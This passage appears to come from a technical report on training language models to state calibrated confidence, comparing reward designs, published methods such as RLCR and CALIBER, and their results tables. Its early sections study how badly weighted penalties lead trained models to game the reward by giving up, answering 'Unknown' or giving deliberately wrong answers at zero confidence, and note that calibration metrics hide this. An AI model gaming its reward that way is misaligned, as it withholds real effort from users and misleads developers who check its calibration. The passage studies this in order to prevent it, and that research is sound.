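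The problem comes from penalizing right answers too heavily when they are given with low confidence. An unbounded penalty for confident errors is harmless by itself. Tan and colleagues construct a reward that equals q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. The reward for a wrong answer falls without limit as q approaches 1, but honest confidence and best effort are still optimal because a right answer never scores lower than a wrong one stated with the same confidence.

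A bounded score can also fail if its weight is too large. With twice the Brier penalty, an honest answer that has probability p of being correct earns an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative for any p between zero and one half.

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic version on a toy task. The model saw between zero and five draws from a random process with five outcomes and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with confidence 0. Trained with the logarithmic reward, it quickly learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time, and ended with an accuracy of 0 and an ECE of 0.00. Trained with the Brier version, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. When they repeated the comparison on questions that require combining facts from several passages, the logarithmic model did not collapse into giving invalid answers, and its accuracy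 was 59.5%, against 62.1% for the Brier model.

Tan and colleagues did find the problem on ordinary questions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a version of the same dataset with some of the source passages removed, and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
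| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The two faulty rewards reduced accuracy most, relative to its starting level, on hard questions, where in theory a model gains most by giving up. Some responses were just "Unknown" with confidence 0. Both rewards drove accuracy almost to zero on one set of maths problems, but reduced it only slightly on an easier set. A developer who tested on easy questions could therefore miss the fault. The ECE would not reveal it either, because a wrong answer with confidence 0 is perfectly calibrated.

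Reducing the penalty can make the logarithmic score safe. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which makes honest attempts optimal whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 203. They saw no sign of the problem with that weight, and they suggest keeping stated confidence within the matching range so that the exception below 1 in 203 doesn't matter in practice.

### What the optimum takes for granted

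These proofs describe the best possible policy, and a trained network may not reach it. They assume the model can set q freely for each question. A real network uses the same parameters for every question, sees a limited number of examples, and stops training at some point. For example, Guo and colleagues' image classifiers were trained to minimise the logarithmic score, which is proper, but still became overconfident on new pictures.

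A model can be far from the best possible and still be calibrated. Suppose the answers a model gives with confidence 0.9 are right 80% of the time. Changing each 0.9 to 0.8 would lower the average Brier penalty on those answers by 0.01. If no such change lowers the penalty, then no stated confidence is systematically too high or too low, so the model is calibrated.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) makes this precise. It defines a post-processing gap as the largest possible reduction in expected loss from applying a smooth function (one that can't jump suddenly) to the model's outputs. It proves that this gap is small exactly when the model has a small smooth calibration error, a measure that replaces the bins of ECE with gradually changing weights. For the logarithmic loss, the function adjusts the model's raw score before it becomes a probability. Dividing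 raw scores by a constant is one such adjustment. It largely fixed the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' chat models, which shows that those models had a large gap.

So a model trained with a proper score will be calibrated if no simple recalibration would improve its score. That is plausible for a large network, since rescaling its outputs should be among the easiest things for it to learn. But the gap between the model's score and the best score a simple recalibration could reach has to be small on the whole distribution of cases, and developers train on only a sample. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) uses this gap to bound the calibration error of models trained on a sample with an L2 penalty, an extra term in the loss that discourages large parameters.

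A small gap doesn't make the model useful either. The calibrated spam filter that gives every email a probability of 0.3 has no gap, because changing 0.3 to any other number wouldn't improve its forecasts. The "true chance" in the proofs also depends on which cases the model can distinguish. Damani and colleagues note that an answer is either right or wrong once it is written, and that the probability describes the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information and computing power.

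The guarantee also applies only to the mix of questions over which the reward is averaged. Suppose the model gets half the training questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 50% of the time, but can't tell the two kinds apart. Stating 70% confidence every time is then optimal and calibrated. For a customer who asks only the second kind, the model will be overconfident by 20 percentage points.

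A proper score rewards a model for matching its confidence to how often its answers are marked correct, so systematic errors in the marking also bias its confidence. If the program that checks answers rejects one in ten correct ones, a model that is always right will learn to report a confidence of 0.9.

When a model can't reach the optimum, the shape of the reward influences whether it overstates or understates its confidence. The Brier score penalizes confidence that is 0.2 too high as much as confidence that is 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues designed other proper rewards that penalize one direction more than the other, and the models they trained mostly erred in the predicted direction. A developer who worries more about overconfidence than excessive caution can choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more.

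### When reinforcement learning is needed

A typed decision model returns a list of probabilities. If the training data include the right option, the Brier or logarithmic penalty is an ordinary formula in those probabilities, and calculus can be used to find how to change each parameter to reduce it. This is supervised learning, with no sampling and no reward in the usual sense.

Reinforcement learning can train the same model less directly. Let p_a be the model's probability for option a, and let c_a be 1 if that option is right and 0 if not. The model picks an option at random according to its probabilities and receives the reward c_a − p_a. Training then makes the picked option more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative. With ∇ for the direction of steepest increase in the parameters, and the reward held fixed during the update, the average update is

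Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ln p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²

The last expression is half the step that reduces the Brier score fastest. Antunes and colleagues credit this observation to an open reimplementation of RLCD. They conclude that reinforcement learning has no advantage here when the label is known, because it reaches the same optimum but adds random variation.

The update varies with the option the model picks. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives a probability of 0.8 to A, which is right, and 0.2 to B. If it picks A, the reward is 0.2 and the update raises A's raw score by 0.04 units. If it picks B, the reward is −0.2 and the update raises A's raw score by 0.16 units. The average increase is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.064 units, and supervised training with half the Brier penalty raises the score by that amount every time.

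A company can therefore call its method reinforcement learning even if, on average, the method trains a typed model just as a supervised Brier loss would. If TypeSafe's synthetic examples came with known answers, TypeSafe didn't need reinforcement learning to make Jev calibrated, though it may have had other reasons to use it.

Gan and colleagues compared the two approaches on SanSi, a typed decision model with 1.4 billion parameters that runs its layers up to eight times before it answers. They trained the model three times with each approach and tested it on about 10,000 decisions. Supervised training with both proper scores gave 72.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.093, while reinforcement learning gave 71.7% and 0.076. The ECE varied by 0.012 to 0.015 between runs of the same method, so the difference in ECE may be due to chance. The model trained with reinforcement learning was slightly worse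 at lowering its confidence when the key evidence was missing.

Sometimes the label is only partly known. Antunes and colleagues give the example of an office that routes a court letter to one of its units. The office finds out whether that unit was the right one, but if it wasn't, the office doesn't learn which unit was. The full Brier penalty can't be computed without knowing the right option, but the reward for the option picked can.

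Models that write out their reasoning need reinforcement learning for another reason. The checker scores a finished text, and a small change in the parameters either leaves that text unchanged or replaces a word, so the score of a single text provides no gradient for training. The average score over every text the model might write does have a gradient, but there are far too many texts to compute it exactly, so reinforcement learning estimates it from a sample. RLCR trains the reasoning, the answer and the confidence together in this way. If the answers are already fixed, a second model can learn by supervised training to predict which of them are right. Damani and colleagues built such classifiers for comparison, but this approach requires running two large models.

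Some systems combine supervised training with reinforcement learning. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to diagnose four abdominal diseases by ordering tests one at a time. The patient records contain the correct diagnosis, so the model learns to name it by supervised training. The records don't contain the correct confidence for a half-finished examination, so supervised training skips the confidence number, and the model learns it in a separate round of reinforcement learning with a clipped logarithmic score. Choosing tests also needs reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the best order to run them in.

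## Published methods for training calibrated confidence, and their results

Many of the published experiments on training calibrated confidence build on RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty to the reward for a right answer.

### One training step of RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that had only been pre-trained. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two passages. Each question came with eight passages. A third of the questions had both of the passages they needed, a third had one and a third had neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

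A training step begins with a prompt that contains the question, the passages and instructions to reason, give an answer, write an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and finish with a confidence between 0 and 1. The model writes 32 responses to this prompt. Because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities, the responses differ in their reasoning and often in their answers and confidence. A program compares each answer with the reference answer and calculates the reward, which is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer with confidence q and −q² for a wrong one. A separate reward encourages the model to follow the format.

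The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's own reward. The difference is the response's advantage. With a group of four, it could look like this:

| Response | Answer | Confidence | RLCR reward | RLCR advantage | Correctness-only advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| B | right | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.45 | +0.50 |
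| C | wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.01 | −0.50 |
| D | wrong | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.50 |

The update makes a response's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The model therefore becomes more likely to repeat response A's reasoning, answer and 0.9 confidence. Responses C and D are both wrong, but the update pushes against C more than four times as strongly as against D. A correctness-only reward would give both the same score.

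Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, so a group with nearly equal rewards produces as strong an update as one that contains some confident mistakes. Damani and colleagues left out this division because they wanted the extreme cases to count for more.

### How well RLCR worked

The researchers compared RLCR with correctness-only training from the same starting model. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter network as a classifier, which used the question and the response to predict whether the correctness-only model's answer was right. The HotpotQA test questions came with all the passages needed to answer them. None of the six other test datasets appeared in training.

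| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR's headline result is an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for correctness-only training. The untrained model's ECE was 0.53. Correctness-only training lowered ECE only because the model got more answers right. After that training, the model's stated confidence was near 100% on almost every answer, so its ECE of 0.37 is its error rate.

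The correctness-only model is also a rather weak baseline, because it never had to state a confidence during training, and at test time the researchers got one by adding a sentence to the end of its response. The classifier is a fairer comparison, and RLCR's ECE is only slightly lower than the classifier's, at 0.03 against 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.21 against 0.24 elsewhere. However, RLCR has the practical advantage of needing one large model instead of two.

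Assigning the same confidence of 0.62 to every HotpotQA answer would give an average Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. RLCR's AUROC was 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. So most of the improvement came from getting the general level of confidence right, and a smaller part came from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

The average over the other datasets hides large differences:

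| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE before training | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
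| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |

On CommonsenseQA, RLCR made calibration much worse. The RLCR model got 91% of the answers right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of its ECE of 0.30, and the rest must be underconfidence. Damani and colleagues point out that the correctness-only model looks well calibrated here by luck. It states confidence between 85% and 100% on every dataset, and its accuracy on this one is about 90%.

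The RLCR prompt includes an instruction to analyze uncertainty, so the improvement might have come from the prompt and not the reward. To check, the researchers gave the correctness-only model the same prompt, which reduced its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09 and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement, which suggests that calibrated confidence may not require long responses.

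The results on maths were less clear. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on maths tests, compared with 0.26 for correctness-only training. The classifier also reached 0.10 and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). RLCR's written analyses of maths were often generic, so the researchers trained another copy on 500 analyses by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, before RLCR training. This reduced ECE to 0.08 and raised AUROC to 0.78. But accuracy on other subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%, because the model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

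RLCR also improved calibration in other models, though by different amounts. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 after RLCR, compared with 0.38 after correctness-only training. The newer Qwen3-8B improved less, with an ECE of 0.23 after RLCR and 0.36 after correctness-only training.

When a model answered the same question several times, weighting each vote by its stated confidence also gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. Only one of several rival answers can be right, so their confidences should add up to no more than 1. The sums stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but went above it on other datasets.

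### Confidence as a bet

Stangel and colleagues (2025) developed an earlier method, *Rewarding Doubt*, which treats confidence as a bet on the answer. As Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe it, a model that states confidence c receives a reward of log(c) if it is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong. Higher confidence therefore raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.

If the model states a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.5, its reward is 0.59 higher when the answer is right and 1.61 lower when it is wrong. The change therefore raises the expected reward only if the answer has more than a 73% chance of being right. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 requires only a chance above 55%. Each further increase requires a higher chance, and the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance.

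Stangel and colleagues keep the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1, where the logarithm could be infinite, and rescale the reward to between −1 and 1. They train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. The method needs to know only whether each answer was right, while some earlier approaches required someone to construct a dataset of correct confidence values.

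A model can also win the bet by giving a deliberately wrong answer, as it can with any proper score used alone. One remedy is to apply the reward only to the part of the response that deals with confidence. Damani and colleagues tested a version of this with the Brier score in place of the logarithm, starting from their correctness-only model. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was fairly good at 0.08. But AUROC was only 0.53, and the Brier score was 0.24, the same as the model would have got by stating 0.62 every time. Its confidence roughly matched its overall accuracy but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues suspect that correctness-only training had left too little variety in the model's responses for it to learn from.

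Another experiment gave the model half a point for saying "I don't know", with no reward for the confidence itself. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, little better than with correctness-only training.

### Decisions from a fixed list

RLCR and *Rewarding Doubt* train the confidence that a model writes as a number. In January 2026, Yaldiz and colleagues studied a setting closer to Jev's, in which a model picks one of a few fixed options and the probability of the chosen option's token is its confidence. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of each of two tasks. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and labeling texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset as "Safe" or "Unsafe".

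Supervised training used the ordinary cross-entropy loss and taught the model to give the right option without any reasoning. In correctness-only reinforcement learning, the model wrote up to 256 tokens, including its reasoning. The last row for each dataset is the researchers' own method. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Dataset used in training | Method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
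| CommonsenseQA | Before training | 67.5% / 0.299 | 77.0% / 0.210 | 80.5% / 0.168 |
| | Supervised | 68.6% / 0.074 | 79.1% / 0.088 | 81.3% / 0.060 |
| | Correctness-only | 73.7% / 0.244 | 81.8% / 0.170 | 83.8% / 0.148 |
| | Yaldiz and colleagues | 73.7% / 0.160 | 79.2% / 0.129 | 82.4% / 0.106 |
| OpenAI moderation | Before training | 82.2% / 0.162 | 74.1% / 0.243 | 81.8% / 0.173 |
| | Supervised | 83.7% / 0.035 | 87.5% / 0.053 | 88.1% / 0.039 |
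| | Correctness-only | 87.8% / 0.122 | 89.0% / 0.110 | 88.8% / 0.107 |
| | Yaldiz and colleagues | 88.6% / 0.087 | 89.6% / 0.071 | 88.5% / 0.071 |

They then tested the same models on a similar dataset for each task, without further training:

| Dataset not used in training | Method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (multiple choice) | Before training | 78.8% / 0.190 | 88.4% / 0.107 | 91.6% / 0.072 |
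| | Supervised | 79.2% / 0.046 | 89.8% / 0.048 | 91.8% / 0.043 |
| | Correctness-only | 86.2% / 0.115 | 92.8% / 0.067 | 94.4% / 0.049 |
| | Yaldiz and colleagues | 88.3% / 0.053 | 93.7% / 0.019 | 95.6% / 0.018 |
| XSTest (moderation) | Before training | 74.9% / 0.230 | 80.9% / 0.182 | 83.6% / 0.155 |
| | Supervised | 76.0% / 0.119 | 86.2% / 0.083 | 86.8% / 0.068 |
| | Correctness-only | 79.8% / 0.202 | 87.8% / 0.122 | 86.2% / 0.135 |
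| | Yaldiz and colleagues | 80.0% / 0.155 | 87.6% / 0.089 | 88.7% / 0.064 |

Correctness-only training usually gave higher accuracy than supervised training but left the models extremely overconfident. The smallest model got 26.3% of CommonsenseQA wrong and had an ECE of 0.244. Reporting 100% confidence on every question would have given an ECE of 0.263, so the model was nearly as overconfident as possible at that accuracy. As with Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, ECE was better than the untrained model's because the trained model made fewer mistakes.

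Supervised training had the lowest ECE in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all six on the datasets used in training. This is the most relevant result for typed decision models because the supervised model is close to being one. It reads a question and assigns probabilities to fixed options without writing anything first, and it became well calibrated through training with an ordinary classification loss. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, though, because only the reinforcement learning models wrote out their reasoning, and that reasoning caused much of their miscalibration.

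To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the untrained models. For every model and task, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in more than 94% of responses, whether or not the decision was right. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows sometimes, and these models rarely gave the decision token a lower probability.

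They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that had led to a different option. The decision switched to the new option between 92% and 100% of the time, and the model still gave it a probability close to 1. By the time the model reaches the decision token, it is just copying the conclusion of the reasoning. The token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, and it can be high even when the reasoning is badly wrong.

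Their remedy is to train the decision token separately. GRPO handles the rest of the response as usual, and they add a cross-entropy loss for the decision token. The loss's target gives the chosen option a probability of 1 if it was right, and otherwise spreads the probability evenly over all the options. Pushing the chosen option's probability any lower might make the model reason its way to one option and pick another, so they didn't.

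This method had lower ECE than correctness-only training in all 12 comparisons. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose in most of them, but fell by 2.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA. The method had lower ECE than supervised training only three times, all on datasets not used in training.

The choice of targets probably explains some of the remaining overconfidence. Suppose a moderation decision has a 70% chance of being right. The average target for the chosen option is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so a model that minimised this loss perfectly would state 0.85 instead of 0.7. The loss therefore isn't a proper scoring rule, although it does make confidence more moderate. With k options and a probability p of being right, the overstatement is (1 − p)/k. For the three models on the moderation data, this is 0.05 to 0.06, compared with measured ECEs of 0.07 to 0.09.

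A user with labelled examples may not need the new method. Yaldiz and colleagues also recalibrated the correctness-only models with isotonic regression, which fits a function that never decreases. This reduced ECE on held-out moderation data to between 0.04 and 0.05, better than their own method achieved without recalibration. Combining the two reduced it to between 0.03 and 0.04. They report no AUROC or Brier score, so we can't tell how well any of the models separated right decisions from wrong ones.

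### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can state its confidence before it starts reasoning, after it has answered, or both. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two estimates need different targets. Before reasoning, the model has seen only the question, so its confidence should match its chance of solving that question. Once it has answered, its confidence should match the chance that the answer it gave is right.

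If the model writes 32 responses to a question and 24 are right, the target for the confidence it states before answering is 0.75 in all 32. The target for the confidence it states after answering is 1 in the 24 right responses and 0 in the 8 wrong ones. Each response earns one point if its answer is right and loses the squared difference between each stated confidence and its target.

When Finlay and colleagues trained all of this at once, the early estimates collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses in the same group. If two responses begin with 0.80 and 0.82 and share a target of 0.75, their penalties are 0.0025 and 0.0049, a difference of about 0.002. The reward for correctness differs by a whole point between a right and a wrong response, so it far outweighs the signal for the early estimate. That signal weakens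 further as the estimates become more alike.

They solved this by first training only the early estimate, for 400 of the 500 training steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one. Both models come from Cohere. The training data were 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. Finlay and colleagues also trained the same models with RLCR and with simplified versions of other methods, which differ in when the model states its confidence and in the target for that confidence. Each cell gives ECE for the 7-billion model and then the 30-billion model.

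| Method | Maths | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0.211 / 0.162 | 0.609 / 0.400 | 0.317 / 0.418 | 0.789 / 0.942 |
| RLCR: after, per answer | 0.092 / 0.029 | 0.149 / 0.130 | 0.161 / 0.144 | 0.546 / 0.437 |
| After, shared target | 0.079 / 0.039 | 0.218 / 0.090 | 0.121 / 0.183 | 0.464 / 0.492 |
| After, average of both targets | 0.059 / 0.027 | 0.127 / 0.100 | 0.141 / 0.119 | 0.540 / 0.374 |
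| Before, shared target | 0.070 / 0.023 | 0.387 / 0.190 | 0.130 / 0.183 | 0.661 / 0.756 |
| CALIBER: before and after | 0.028 / 0.022 | 0.093 / 0.025 | 0.082 / 0.111 | 0.296 / 0.399 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE in seven of the eight comparisons. On maths, it was slightly less accurate than correctness-only training, at 78.0% against 78.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 81.7% against 83.3% for the 30-billion-parameter model. Other methods were often slightly better at ranking answers. On GPQA, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC was 0.585 with CALIBER and 0.622 with the shared target after answering.

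The 30-billion model that stated its confidence only beforehand is a real example of the constant forecaster. Its ECE on maths was 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, no better than chance. Its accuracy and ECE on each of the four datasets are consistent with an average stated confidence of about 0.80. That is close to its 83% accuracy on maths but far above its 5% accuracy on SimpleQA.

CALIBER's second number does respond to the reasoning. In one problem, a person catches flu, and after two rounds of infection 196 people have it. The model had to work out how many people each patient infects per round. It began with a confidence of 0.80, set up the wrong equation, found that it had no whole-number solution and guessed 14. It then lowered its confidence to 0.30. (The answer is 13.)

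It is less clear whether the early estimate caused the better calibration. In the 7-billion-parameter model it was informative on maths, averaging 0.79 before right answers and 0.63 before wrong ones. In the 30-billion-parameter model the averages were 0.94 and 0.91, and on SimpleQA that model's early estimate averaged 0.88 before both right and wrong answers. The warm-up doesn't seem to have given the larger model a useful early estimate, yet the confidence it stated afterwards was still well calibrated on maths and GPQA.

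Finlay and colleagues also swapped the targets, so that the early number was trained to predict the correctness of the individual answer and the later one the group's success rate. On maths, this made little difference to the 7-billion model's ECE (0.024 swapped, 0.028 unswapped). On all three datasets outside maths, swapping made both models worse. For the 30-billion model on TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.111 to 0.256. Part of the 30-billion model's difference may come from the training schedule, because they describe 400 steps of preparation and 100 of joint training for the swapped version, while the 30-billion CALIBER model had 100 and 400.

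### Does the choice of reward matter?

In July 2026, Tan and colleagues compared 13 reward functions on Qwen2.5-3B and some of them on two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. Training Qwen2.5-3B with the Brier or logarithmic score but no reward for correct answers reduced its accuracy to almost zero on every dataset. Adding a reward for correct answers prevented this collapse on some datasets, even with the doubled Brier or full logarithmic penalty. On others, the model still lost much or all of its accuracy under those two penalties.

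The choice among rewards that avoid these faults had little effect on accuracy. On ordinary HotpotQA questions, accuracy was between 64.4% and 65.5% for the eight rewards that train confidence, and 65.7% for the correctness-only reward. On medium-difficulty maths problems from the Big-Math dataset, accuracy was between 74.3% and 75.7% for all nine.

These rewards differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. The Brier reward gives a quiz from the previous section with cut-off t the weight 2(1 − t). One family of rewards divides this weight by 1 + kt, which makes the strict quizzes count for less. An overconfident model loses most on strict quizzes, so the penalty for overconfidence shrinks as k grows. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores weights all the quizzes equally, which penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true chance is 0.7, the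 hybrid's penalty is 0.13 for stating 0.9 and 0.05 for stating 0.5, while the Brier reward's penalty is 0.04 for either.

As this predicts, correctness-only training left the models most overconfident, and a reward with k = 1,000 was only slightly better. On Big-Math, both the Brier reward and the hybrid produced well-calibrated confidence. The trend held for the other models and datasets, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, a harder maths dataset. Tan and colleagues attribute the exception to a high rate of badly formatted responses.

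On DeepMath-103K, Qwen2.5-3B got 33% of the easy problems right after training with the hybrid reward, compared with 53% after correctness-only training, although in theory the hybrid never gives the model a reason to answer wrongly. The hybrid may reward progress on hard problems too little. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.016 to its expected reward, compared with 0.03 for the Brier reward and 0.1 for the correctness-only reward.

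Damani and colleagues found a similarly small difference when they replaced the Brier penalty in RLCR with a logarithmic one. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.03 with the Brier penalty and 0.07 with the logarithmic one, and on the six other datasets it was 0.21 with both. Finlay and colleagues used the same squared penalty in every calibration reward, but reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE on maths from 0.092 to 0.028 by changing when the model stated its confidence and what target that confidence had to match. So once a developer has avoided the faulty rewards, the exact formula probably matters less than which confidence estimate it trains and what target that estimate has to match.

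### Failures the methods share

Every method that trained a written confidence did badly on SimpleQA, where nearly all the models' answers were wrong. After CALIBER training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 0.34 and the 30-billion-parameter model gave them 0.44, though only one answer in twenty was right. Damani and colleagues say RLCR's error outside its training domain is often high in absolute terms. The training data also affected calibration. With the same basic reward, the same model had an ECE of 0.34 on SimpleQA after training on HotpotQA and 0.54 after training on maths.

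Another common weakness is the way answers are marked. In one of Damani and colleagues' examples, the model had to give an actor's nationality without the passage that states it. It answered "French" with confidence 0.4. The marking program accepts only exact matches, so this was marked wrong because the reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French". A model trained this way learns how often its wording matches the reference. For maths, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers because marking errors could make training unstable. Real business decisions are usually harder to mark than such problems.

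Some of the published results are likely to be slightly too good. Yaldiz and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and picked the one that did best on the test set. Finlay and colleagues chose theirs by ECE and AUROC on the same maths questions they report results on. The results on each paper's other datasets are better evidence because those datasets weren't used to make these choices, though Yaldiz and colleagues may have selected versions separately on some of theirs.

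The models in these studies are small by current standards. Apart from the 30-billion-parameter model in the CALIBER experiments, none has more than about 8 billion parameters. Yaldiz and colleagues saw no consistent change in calibration between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The 30-billion CALIBER model was better calibrated than the 7-billion one on maths and GPQA but worse on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and the two also differ in architecture. These results give no reliable way to predict how the methods would work on a much larger model.

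## What synthetic data can teach about confidence

A proper score trains a model to predict the labels in its training data, whether or not those labels are true. This matters for Jev because, according to *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), TypeSafe's chief executive told TechCrunch that Jev's training data are all synthetic. A made-up case has no real outcome to use as its label. A program can compute the label, another model can supply it, or the model in training can derive it from its own confidence. What a model learns about confidence depends mostly on which of these sources the developer uses.

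### Problems with known probabilities

A program that generates a problem can often compute the exact probability of each answer. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) used such problems to train 12 open language models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt is a request for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and spread.

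Baldelli and colleagues trained each model in two ways. With soft targets, the model learns the right probability for every next token. Suppose the valid answers are 12, 15 and 20, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the model writes one digit at a time. The target for the first digit is 0.75 for "1" and 0.25 for "2". After a "1", it is 2/3 for "2" and 1/3 for "5". With hard targets, the program draws complete answers from the distribution and the model learns to predict them, so the answer would be 12 in about half of its training examples. Hard targets carry less information per example and needed about ten times as many updates. When they gave both methods the same number of updates, they found no significant difference between the two.

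The researchers trained the models on 24 families of distributions and kept another 12 for testing. One of the 12 has four separate peaks, while no training family has more than one peak inside its range. To measure the error, they drew 1,000 numbers per prompt and calculated how far these lay, on average, from where the target distribution would put them. Training typically cut this error to between a quarter and a half of its earlier size, both on new families and on new settings of familiar ones. Adjusting the randomness of the untrained models' output didn't achieve the same result.

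Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. Language models asked for a random city tend to name the same few. Training with soft targets raised the share of distinct answers that Qwen3-14B gave to such requests from 11% to 49%. The share rose significantly for 8 of the 12 models but fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. The models also had to write multiple-choice questions with the right answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Most spread them more evenly after training, but soft-target training also made seven of the models write more questions that the researchers' program couldn't read.

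The training also made most of the models worse at other tasks. Eight of the 12 did best on a set of five general ability tests before they were trained, and scores on school maths problems fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without reasoning discourages the models from reasoning when they need to.

Matching a distribution described in a prompt is different from estimating one's own chance of error. If a prompt describes a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the model only has to reproduce the given probability. A prompt asking when a treaty was signed doesn't contain the chance that the model will get the date wrong. A model could therefore match every described distribution perfectly and still report 99% confidence in factual answers that are wrong half the time.

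### Learning a probability from single outcomes

A decision model has to work out the probability from the case it is given. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) tested this with *this-that-model-1.0*, an open typed decision model with about 2 billion parameters. In one task, the model is given a maze and an intended move and has to give the probability that the move will not end in a collision. The machinery carries out the intended move with a stated probability and otherwise makes one of the other moves at random.

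Suppose there are four possible moves and the reliability is 0.7. Each unintended move then has a probability of 0.1. If the intended move and only one of the others are safe, the chance of avoiding a collision is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. If the intended move hits a wall but two of the others are safe, the chance is 0.2. The program calculates this probability but doesn't give it to the model. Each training example contains only the outcome of one attempt, collision or no collision.

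The model's probabilities were fairly close to the hidden ones. The published score implies a typical error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 22 for a forecaster that always states the average probability. The model also did better than a rule that copies the reliability from the prompt and ignores the maze. Its accuracy was about 75%, almost the highest possible because the machinery is random. Training with a proper score can therefore teach a model to estimate probabilities it was never shown, as the theory predicts, at least on the kind of problem it trained on.

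The training objective combines cross-entropy with the Brier score. For examples that record only an outcome, Cheng and colleagues use reinforcement learning. If p_i is the model's probability for option i and option y is what happened, the reward they want to maximise is

2p_y − Σ p_i²

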